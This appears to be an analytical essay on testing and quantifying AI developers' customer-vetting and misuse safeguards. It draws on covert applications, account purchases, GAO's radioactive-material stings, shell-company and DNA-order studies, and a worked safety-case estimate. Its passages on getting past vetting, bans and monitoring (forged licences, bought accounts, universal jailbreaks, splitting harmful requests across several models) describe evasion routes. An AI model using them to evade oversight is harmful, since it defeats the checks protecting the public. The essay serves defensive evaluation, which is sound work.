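The check can be proportionate to the event. An email may be enough to explain a busy month, while a change of ownership may justify a new application. The developer should also compare current use with use at the time of approval, because a patient attacker can avoid sudden changes. An account whose requests grow by 10% a month will send more than three times as many after a year, without any sudden jump.

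## Testing the controls before relying on them

A developer can test whether its vetting stops impostors by having testers pose as legitimate customers. Real intrusions are weaker evidence because the developer sees only the impostors who got in and were later noticed. When the operator of a banned biology platform regained access to Claude within days, Anthropic learned that a ban could fail, but not how many other banned users had tried to return and given up. In a planned test, the developer knows how many attempts its testers made, so it can calculate how often they succeed.

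### Applying, buying and misusing on purpose

In a covert application, testers with no legitimate need apply for an access tier. The reviewers don't know about the test, so they handle the application like any other. Someone senior outside the vetting team should authorize the test in writing, keep a list of the applications and be reachable if a reviewer calls the police. Once the testers have access, they send one harmless request to confirm that it works, and the developer closes the account.

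Some of the applicants should be genuine professionals, because otherwise a team that refused everybody would get a perfect score. The developer can also send pairs of applications that differ in only one respect. For example, two testing firms might be identical except that one firm's only client belongs to the firm's owner. If reviewers approve both equally often, they aren't using that warning sign.

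The law limits how realistic a test can be. Forging a passport is generally a crime even if the developer approves, so testers would use their own documents and misstate only their employer or purpose. The developer would need laboratory tests to learn how well its checks catch forgeries. Independent researchers also need permission first, because giving false information in an application for OpenAI's cybersecurity program is a breach of contract.

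Covert applications don't test whether people can avoid vetting by buying an account from someone who passed it. The developer can test this by buying accounts advertised as having access to a restricted tier and recording the price, the delivery time and what each account can do. A working account can also help investigators find out whether the owner or a thief sold it. The developer should cap its spending, because each purchase may pay a criminal.

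The developer needs a customer's help to test how well it detects misuse after approval. Suppose two employees of the forty-person testing company agree to send requests outside their approved work, such as asking for a way into a mock water plant. The developer doesn't tell its monitoring staff about the plan and records how long they take to react. The employees should use their ordinary accounts, since a special test account may have different safeguards.

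A real insider could claim that her harmful requests were part of such a test. Someone outside both teams should therefore hold a dated list of the planned requests, and staff should treat any harmful request that isn't on the list as real.

### The ban evaluation

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, red team members receive a time penalty for each ban instead of losing their accounts. The size of the penalty is based on the ban evaluation, in which a separate team tries to get past the know-your-customer checks, as a banned user would have to. Experts then adjust the result for methods the team can't legally use.

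The developer adds the penalty to the time that the main team spends evading the other safeguards. Suppose a novice without any safeguards in his way would send Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time he needs to evade the safeguards for those r requests, including the time he loses to bans. The paper assumes that he then has the same chance of causing the harm as he would have had without safeguards, only later:

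p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the novice's chance of success without safeguards, and p_post is his chance with them. If the work would take 60 days without safeguards, evading the filters adds 20 days, and four bans add five days each, he finishes after 100 days instead of the 80 it would take without the bans. The bans therefore reduce the risk only if some novices would give up between day 80 and day 100, and the developer relies on experts to estimate how many would.

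The result depends on how hard the testers try. The paper recommends hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, and paying them a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the measured risk. They shouldn't own shares in the developer, since shareholders may want the launch to go ahead. They should have a cash budget and access to black markets, as a novice attacker would, and know as much about the safeguards as that attacker could.

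The paper suggests that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks, and might even take the figure from existing studies. This seems too optimistic. Unchanged checks can become easier to get past, for example because image generators improve or a new reseller opens. The paper recommends testing the other safeguards continuously, and the same reasoning applies to the ban evaluation.

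The model also accounts only for the attacker's time. If a banned novice can buy a replacement account in an hour, the equation includes the hour he loses but not the money he spends. The testers should therefore be free to spend money when that is faster.

A developer could use the same design to measure whether an impostor could get into a vetted tier, which the ban evaluation doesn't do. A separate team would start with no access, try to get approved and record how long it took.

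### Sham companies and radioactive material

Other industries have had to vet their customers for much longer, and investigators have covertly tested the vetting in some of them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing system for radioactive material three times. Hospitals and industry use this material, but terrorists could spread it with an ordinary explosive in a "dirty bomb". Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing.

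GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes the 2007 test. The other results come from a 2016 report, also called *Nuclear Security*, and from GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds the number of shell companies in the latest test.

| Report | What investigators tried | Result | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | One company that existed only on paper applied for a licence | It got a genuine licence, which investigators altered to secure commitments for a dangerous quantity | NRC added screening criteria, a checklist and site visits to unknown applicants |
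| 2016 | Three fictitious companies with empty rented premises applied for licences | Site visits stopped two; the third got a licence, and investigators again secured commitments for a dangerous quantity | NRC trained officials to look harder, and in 2019 updated its guidance on in-person visits |
| 2022 | Five shell companies used counterfeit licences to order material | Two US sellers shipped it; another purchase failed because of the false licence | NRC reminded licence holders of the rules, but a stricter rule failed |

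In 2007, investigators hardly needed to leave their office. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* dates the next applications to the first half of 2015, and by then an official had to visit the premises. The investigators did not try to make the empty rooms look like a business. Scrutiny by two officials ended the applications they were reviewing, but the third official accepted the investigators' assurances. A test of AI vetting should therefore spread its applications across reviewers, because the strength of a control that depends on judgment can vary from one reviewer to another.

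In its 2022 test, GAO forged a licence instead of applying for one, so the improved site visits made no difference. It ordered a small enough quantity from each seller that they could accept a copy of the licence without confirming it with the regulator. Both American sellers may have followed the rules when they accepted the forgery. GAO refused each delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or seller. By buying from two sellers, GAO also showed that someone could combine small purchases into a quantity that would normally require stricter checks.

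A foreign seller caught the forgery by contacting the state regulator, which alerted the FBI. GAO notes that the seller had no duty to check and a financial interest in not checking. This is good evidence for checking a credential with its issuer, whatever the document looks like. Like these sellers, an AI developer that accepts an uploaded accreditation certificate can either rely on the document or check with the issuer.

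According to NRC (2024), the proposed rule would have required every seller of such quantities to confirm the licence. The commissioners tied 2–2, and in March 2024 NRC announced that it could not decide. GAO reports that by March 2026 NRC had done nothing further and had postponed work on making licences harder to forge. NRC officials had argued that the likely consequences of a dirty bomb made from these quantities were too small to justify an emergency order, but GAO expected hundreds of deaths from evacuations and billions of dollars in damage. A successful covert test doesn't establish how serious the weakness is, so its sponsors can still disagree about whether to fix it.

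The samples are far too small to estimate a rate. One success in three applications is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. GAO could refute an absence claim by finding a single way in, but a developer would need many more attempts to support such a claim.

### Emails to company-formation agents

An AI developer that looks up an applicant in a company register relies partly on whoever set the company up. Formation agents create companies for clients, and international rules require them to identify the real owner. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of these agents to see whether they would ask who the real owner was.

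In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues compare that first round, in 2010–11, with a second in 2020–21. In the first, they made 7,146 approaches by email to almost 3,800 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. Most agents didn't reply. Of those that did, 22% were willing to form a company without any identification.

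The researchers also calculated that, worldwide, a customer would have to approach about 11 agents on average to get such an offer. In offshore financial centres, which have a reputation for secrecy, the average was more than 25, compared with about ten in the wealthy countries of the OECD. American agents rarely replied, but more than 40% of those who did asked for no identification.

The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other signs of risk, and agents took little notice. BYU News reports that agents were more likely, on average, to bend the rules when an email contained hints of bribery or corruption. Only signs of terrorist financing and a mention of the US tax authority deterred them. A developer could use the same design to check whether its reviewers respond to warning signs or just collect documents.

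Ten years of stricter rules seem to have changed little. In the second round, 10% of approaches led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7%, and the share of agents who asked for authenticated documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues treat the decline cautiously, because the two rounds covered different pools of agents. Several countries had meanwhile introduced public registers of company owners but did not check what people entered, so the British register, for example, listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven".

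The test had limits. The researchers never bought a company, so some agents might have asked for identification later. They also counted agents who ignored every email as compliant because the customer got nothing, though these agents may not have been careful. An AI developer should likewise avoid counting applications that nobody has read as evidence that its vetting works.

The comparison with AI is closest for intermediaries. Only a few developers make leading models, but if dozens of resellers and product makers offer the same model, an attacker needs only one that doesn't vet its customers. The results are also directly relevant to business verification, because a registered company may have an owner whom nobody has identified.

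### Test orders for influenza DNA

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested companies that make DNA to order, with law enforcement's knowledge. The researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and sometimes of the toxin ricin, from 38 suppliers. They disguised the fragments lightly enough that a supplier following the official US guidance at the time should have recognized them. The test reflects screening practices as of October 2023, according to an article reposted by UNMC, a medical center in Nebraska, and the findings became public in 2024.

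The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was an office without a laboratory. Even so, 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped influenza fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the work. That supplier had recognized the ricin, but it shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

The suppliers broke no law, because US rules cover the complete sequences and not the fragments. Several members of the industry's screening consortium later told the researchers that they had recognized the sequences but shipped them anyway, since each piece was legal and harmless by itself. They feared losing customers to less careful competitors if they asked questions. The test therefore couldn't show which suppliers had recognized the sequences. A developer testing its own staff can find this out by reading the reviewers'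 notes. If the reviewers missed the warning signs, they need better tools or training, but if they saw the signs and approved the application anyway, the developer has to change its rules or incentives.

Telling the suppliers about the weakness had little effect. After law enforcement was supposed to have spoken with them, the researchers ordered again from eight American suppliers outside the consortium, this time without disguising the fragments. All eight shipped them, and none checked the customer's identity.

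Legal pressure seems to have worked better. In 2024, word spread that French law covers some fragments, and suppliers serving French researchers began to adopt screening tools they had previously declined. The United States still had no universal screening requirement in February 2026, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which cites experts' estimate that 20% of orders for synthetic DNA go unscreened. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering biology consortium EBRC, sets out plans for further tests, partly to find dangerous sequences that the screening systems miss.

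A user can divide a harmful project among several AI developers' models so that each developer sees only a harmless part. A developer can't discover this weakness by testing only its own controls. Several developers would have to run a joint test in which one team spreads its requests across all their models, then compare what each of them noticed.

The analogy is weaker in other respects, because these suppliers were handling single orders that they had no legal duty to refuse, whereas an AI developer sets its own criteria for a tier and can watch a customer for months. The 95% success rate against DNA suppliers therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often a similar test would succeed against a trusted-access program. The test is better evidence that voluntary checks can fail at almost every company at once if careful companies lose business by applying them.

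### What a run of failed attempts can prove

Suppose a developer sends 30 covert applications and its reviewers refuse them all. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If one such application in ten could succeed, a run of 30 failures would still happen about 4% of the time. To find the highest success rate p that n failures in a row leave plausible at 95% confidence, the developer can solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

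If none of 30 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 10%. If none of 300 succeeds, it is about 1%. With no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. If one of the 30 applications succeeded, the limit would rise to about 15%.

The difference between letting 10% and 1% of impostors through matters when several real ones apply. If 20 apply in a year, the chance that at least one gets in is 88% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower.

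A developer would find it hard to send 300 convincing applications. Each sham firm needs a history, and reviewers might become suspicious if dozens of similar firms suddenly applied to a small program. Sending five applications a month would take five years, and by then the criteria, tiers and reviewers would probably have changed, so the oldest results would no longer apply to the current controls. Most developers can therefore show only that the success rate is below a few percent. They can test a single step, such as document checks, thousands of times, but that won't show whether someone could bypass the step.

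The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Thirty applications built on the same invented company history are closer to one attempt than to 30, because a reviewer who recognizes one as fake will probably recognize the rest.

A larger sample doesn't help if the testers don't resemble real adversaries. If employees spend an afternoon on each of three hundred fake applications and fail to get approved, their failures show that the vetting can stop careless impostors, but almost nothing about whether it would stop GTG-1002, the state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code and could afford to run a front company for a year. The developer should state how much time, money and skill its testers had, and limit its claim to adversaries with no more than those resources. At least one team of testers should have months to prepare.

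Real adversaries also choose their route. Suppose testers make ten attempts by each of five routes, and four attempts by one route succeed while all the others fail. The overall success rate is 8%, but an attacker who learns which route works can expect to succeed about 40% of the time. A safety case should use the rate for the route that succeeds most often.

### What to record

The results are easier to compare from one test to the next if the developer records the same five measures each time.

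| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Share of unqualified test applicants whom reviewers approve | Averaging strong and weak routes |
| False refusal | Share of qualified test applicants who fail to get access | Leaving out those who give up |
| Cost of access | Total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes | Counting only the attempts that worked |
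| Time to access | Working hours and calendar days from the first preparations to the first usable answer | Starting the clock when the application arrives |
| Time to detection | Days from the first misuse to the suspension of access | Leaving out misuse that nobody noticed |

A developer should report the first two measures together, because it can improve either one by making the other worse. For example, if it starts requiring two certifications per firm, it should report both how many more impostors and how many more honest firms it refused.

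The cost of getting in depends on both the price of an attempt and the success rate. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, an attacker should expect to spend about $20,000. The novice in the published example safety case has up to $30,000 and could afford that. This estimate assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. The developer can make later attempts harder by linking applications that share a device, an address or an owner.

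Time to detection is the easiest measure to misreport. Suppose ten approved testers begin to misuse their access, and staff catch six of them after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 days. Those six average five days. But the other four were still active when the test ended after 30 days, so the median for all ten is nine and a half days, and the true average is at least 15. A developer that reported only the five-day figure could wrongly claim that it usually removes malicious users within a week.

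The developer should also decide before the test which results would make it pause approvals or close a tier. After a bad result, the people who want to keep the program running have a reason to argue that the testers were unrealistically skilled or that the weakness isn't serious.

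## Estimating how far the claim holds

A developer that has tested its controls has several error rates, such as how often reviewers approve impostors and how often thieves take over accounts. It has to combine these rates to estimate how far the claim that its users are vetted professionals holds. The example below shows how, using invented inputs.

### A worked estimate

Suppose 10,010 people apply for an access tier and ten of them are malicious. After vetting, the developer refuses nine of the ten, along with 5% of the honest applicants. It has then approved 9,500 honest users and one malicious user, and turned away 500 honest people.

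More accounts end up with malicious users after approval, because thieves take over 0.5% of the honest accounts in a year, and one honest professional in 10,000 turns malicious.

| Why the claim is false for an account | Invented input | Expected accounts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting admitted an impostor | 10 malicious applicants, 90% refused | 1 |
| A thief took over an honest user's account | 0.5% of 9,500 | 47.5 |
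| An approved professional turned malicious | 1 in 10,000 of 9,500 | About 1 |
| Total | | About 49.5, or 0.5% of approved accounts |

This total leaves out lent log-ins. If 2% of the honest users lent theirs to colleagues, that would add 190 accounts and raise the share to 2.5%. The total also leaves out strangers who reach the model through an intermediary.

An estimate like this can look more precise than it is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calls its own risk calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argues that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. It also warns that a developer that chooses very cautious values for every input risks "crying wolf". The estimate is most useful for finding which inputs change the answer.

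### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Accounts for which the claim is false | Share of approved accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 0.52% |
| Vetting refuses 99% of malicious applicants | 48.6 | 0.51% |
| Vetting refuses no malicious applicants | 58.5 | 0.61% |
| Thieves take over half as many accounts | 25.7 | 0.27% |
| Ten times as many professionals turn malicious | 58.0 | 0.61% |

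Raising the refusal rate for malicious applicants from 90% to 99% removes less than one case, while halving account theft removes about 24. A developer that only wanted to raise the share of genuine users would therefore spend its money on account security.

So few malicious people applied that more than 99% of accounts would belong to the right users even if vetting let every malicious applicant through. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that 99% of its accounts belong to the right users without effective vetting, so a high share is poor evidence that the vetting stops anyone.

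The result also depends on whether the developer counts accounts over a year or at one moment. If the developer cuts off a thief after a week on average, thieves hold about 0.9 accounts at any given time. The impostor may stay all year, and an insider who turns malicious at a random time and escapes detection is active for half the year on average. The claim would then be false for about 2.4 accounts at any given time. By this count, better vetting would remove about as many of those accounts as ending account theft altogether. The developer should state in its safety case which count it uses.

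### Weighting cases by skill and intent

So far, a thief who wants free images counts as much as a professional who wants to attack hospitals. The example safety case offers a way to distinguish them, because it estimates the harm that a model adds. In simplified form:

added harm = a × D × (P_with − P_without)

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. P_with is an attacker's chance of success with the safeguarded model, and P_without is the chance without any model. The paper averages these chances over the time attackers are willing to spend.

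A developer could apply the same formula to each group of users. Opportunistic thieves would get a low weight because few of them attempt serious harm. A skilled insider might attempt it and do great damage, but her weight would be lower if she could have succeeded without the model. The weights below are invented too.

| Group | Accounts in a year | Weight per account | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
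| Opportunistic thieves | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Skilled thieves | 2.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Impostors who passed vetting | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Malicious insiders | 0.95 | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 49.45 | | 240 |

Insiders make up 2% of these accounts but 40% of the weighted total. With these weights, better vetting removes 45 points from the total, about the same as halving either account theft or the insider rate, each of which removes 47.5. If an insider's weight were 1,000 instead of 100, insiders would account for 87% of the total and better vetting would remove only 4% of it.

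Published misuse cases help only a little in choosing the weights. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals, which shows how varied the users are but not how common each kind is. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one of the report's cases, which concerned distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's strongest models, but it covers only misuse the company could detect. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If they do, counts of known cases would give the most dangerous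 people too little weight.

A developer should therefore try several sets of weights and report whether its decision to deploy changes. If the decision depends on whether an insider counts as 100 or 1,000 thieves, the developer should say so in the safety case.

### When failures happen together

The estimate adds up average rates, which works badly when one event can affect thousands of accounts. Suppose 2,000 of the honest users log in through one intermediary, which has a 5% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them. The expected number of false accounts rises from 49.5 to about 149, or 1.6% of the total. But the developer will probably never see a year like that average, because the share stays at 0.5% in 19 years out of 20 and jumps to about 21% in the other.

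A safety case should therefore report the bad year separately. The example safety case does something similar for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question. In its simulation, all safeguards fail suddenly and, with the example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has a one-month limit for corrections, so it would have time to act. The same simulation for a breached intermediary would give a much worse result if the tier provided working exploits, because the thieves could use one within hours.

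Layers of defense can also fail together. If vetting misses one malicious person in ten and monitoring misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent. A group that can afford to set up a convincing security firm can probably also make its requests fit that firm's business. For such a group, the combined failure rate could be close to one in ten.

Anthropic's missing biological filters were a failure of this kind, since a single setting disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published before the company found the gap, describes regular tests that sent identical prompts through its own platform and two cloud services to check that each blocked the same content. Such tests can't reveal a failure on a route the developer doesn't test, such as Anthropic's human-feedback platforms.

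### The claim that the evidence would support

Suppose the developer replaces two of the invented inputs with measurements. It examines 2,000 randomly chosen accounts and finds that thieves took control of ten during the year. Its reviewers approve three of 30 covert applications. These results match the original inputs of 0.5% and 10%, but the samples are small. The true theft rate could plausibly be as high as 0.92%, and the true approval rate for impostors as high as 27%. If both were at their upper limits, the claim would be false for about 91 accounts, or just under 1%.

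The developer could then write: "We estimate that, in the year to September 30, 2026, thieves, impostors and malicious insiders used fewer than 1% of the accounts approved for this tier. The estimate excludes accounts that users lent to colleagues and assumes that at most one professional in 10,000 turned malicious."

It could not write "No malicious actor has access to this tier." Even if nobody ever stole an account, the original inputs give only a 13% chance that the tier contains neither an impostor nor a malicious insider. If vetting refused 99% of malicious applicants and only one professional in 100,000 turned malicious, that chance would rise to 82%, leaving almost a one-in-five chance that the claim is false even without account theft.

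If the safety case needs this stronger claim, the developer could make the tier much smaller. With 100 approved people, two malicious applicants, a 99% refusal rate and the original insider rate, the chance of having no malicious user would be about 97%, again leaving out theft. With so few users, the developer could also interview every applicant and review every session.

The alternative is to add safeguards that work even against a malicious user, so that the argument no longer needs the stronger claim. Anthropic did this when it routed dual-use biology requests from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5 until it could offer vetted access. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but broader blocking. A developer could also keep blocking the most dangerous requests even for approved users, and could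 require a second person to approve each job in an exploit tier.

### A model entry for a safety case

The entry below is for the hypothetical developer. A reviewer can read it in a few minutes, and it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the year to September 30, 2026, thieves, impostors and malicious insiders used fewer than 1% of the accounts approved for the exploit-development tier. |
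| Role in the safety case | Supports the estimate of small-scale misuse. Does not support any claim that the tier has no malicious users. |
| Evidence | Audit of 2,000 random accounts: 10 taken over (plausible range 0.24–0.92%). Covert applications: 3 of 30 approved (plausible range 2–27%). Insider rate: assumed to be 1 in 10,000. |
| Estimate | About 49 of 9,501 accounts, or 0.5%. With the two measured rates at their upper limits, about 91, or just under 1%. |
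| Date | Written November 2, 2026. Expires March 31, 2027, even if nothing changes. |
| Known gaps | Nobody has measured lending or the insider rate. At 1 insider in 1,000, and with the measured rates at their upper limits, the share would exceed 1%. The audit may miss careful thieves. Customers with zero data retention were outside the audit. |
| Owner | The head of trusted access, by name. A reviewer outside that team approves every change to this entry. |
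| Events that void the claim | One breach exposes 46 or more accounts. A new intermediary offers the tier. Approved accounts exceed 12,000. The model gains a capability that the vetting criteria don't cover. The developer changes its identity-checking supplier. Reviewers approve more than 8 of the next 30 covert applicants. |
| What happens then | New approvals stop within one working day. The owner corrects the claim within 30 days, or the developer withdraws the safety case that relies on it. |

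The limit is 46 accounts because a breach of that size would by itself raise the estimated total from 49 accounts to more than 1% of approved accounts. A developer can calculate most such limits in advance, which is easier than arguing about them after a breach.

The field for the claim's role keeps people from using the claim to support more than it can. Without that field, someone writing a later safety case could copy the 1% figure into an argument about catastrophic misuse, where one account is enough to cause the harm.

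### How Anthropic's published reports compare

Several Anthropic reports discuss vetted users, and they are strongest in describing the process. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers customers whom the company exempted from its biological and chemical classifiers. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance" for these users. According to the redacted public version, staff vet these customers by hand and consider whether the organization is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its information. The report also lists monitoring and security requirements and concludes that abuse of an exemption is "overall unlikely", but it gives no rate.

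The same report gives much better figures for jailbreaks. Of 339 testers who got past an earlier version of the classifiers on one question, only four got answers to all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic also predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Unlike "overall unlikely", these numbers can be checked against later events.

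Anthropic chose a mostly qualitative standard because it judged that real-world statistics couldn't support a confident estimate of catastrophic harm. This reason is convincing for the chance of a biological attack, because such attacks are rare and hard to study. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the error rate of vetting, which a developer can measure with covert applications.

According to the February 2026 Risk Report, one large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions that depended on this vetting, and a few hundred other users had exemptions too. Anthropic was also willing to offer Claude Gov, its product for classified US government networks, without the classifiers to any authorized user it had the capacity to serve. Anthropic now called abuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

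If the yearly rate of malicious insiders is one in 10,000, a group of 10,000 exempt people has a 63% chance of including at least one in a year. Anthropic's judgment could still be right, because very few malicious insiders would want a biological weapon. But the public text doesn't give the rate of malicious insiders or the share who are dangerous, so readers can't check the judgment. To protect public safety, Anthropic redacted some of the material on vetting, so its internal version may contain more.

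Anthropic had also improved the process by then. Since November 2025, it had granted exemptions at large organizations to individual employees who could show a need, instead of to the whole organization. It had added criteria for judging whether a customer's activities could substantially increase the risk of harm. These changes probably reduced the number of people who could misuse an exemption, but the report doesn't include an estimate of how much.

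The 2025 report comes closest to the model entry in describing events that would void a claim. Anthropic listed changes it would watch for, including leaked log-ins from exempt organizations and differences in safeguards between products. If a change could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But Anthropic set no threshold for most of these changes, such as how many leaked log-ins would be too many.

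Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives rough probabilities for the steps towards an attack with a new biological weapon. According to thezvi, it gives each capable group a 1–10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low and distrusts arguments that multiply the probabilities of a series of unlikely steps. He could make that objection only because Anthropic had published the steps. He also complains that Anthropic doesn't strictly define its overall ratings, such as "low" and "very low", so its later change to the February rating is hard to interpret.

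Anthropic's figures on mistaken bans can't replace an error rate for vetting, because they don't show how many impostors its reviewers approved for an exemption. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, or about 11%, up from 3% in the previous six months.

Developers have good reason to keep the details of vetting secret, since a list of reviewers' checks would help impostors prepare. They have less reason to withhold the results, because a developer could reveal that its reviewers approved three of 30 covert applicants without describing any of the applications.
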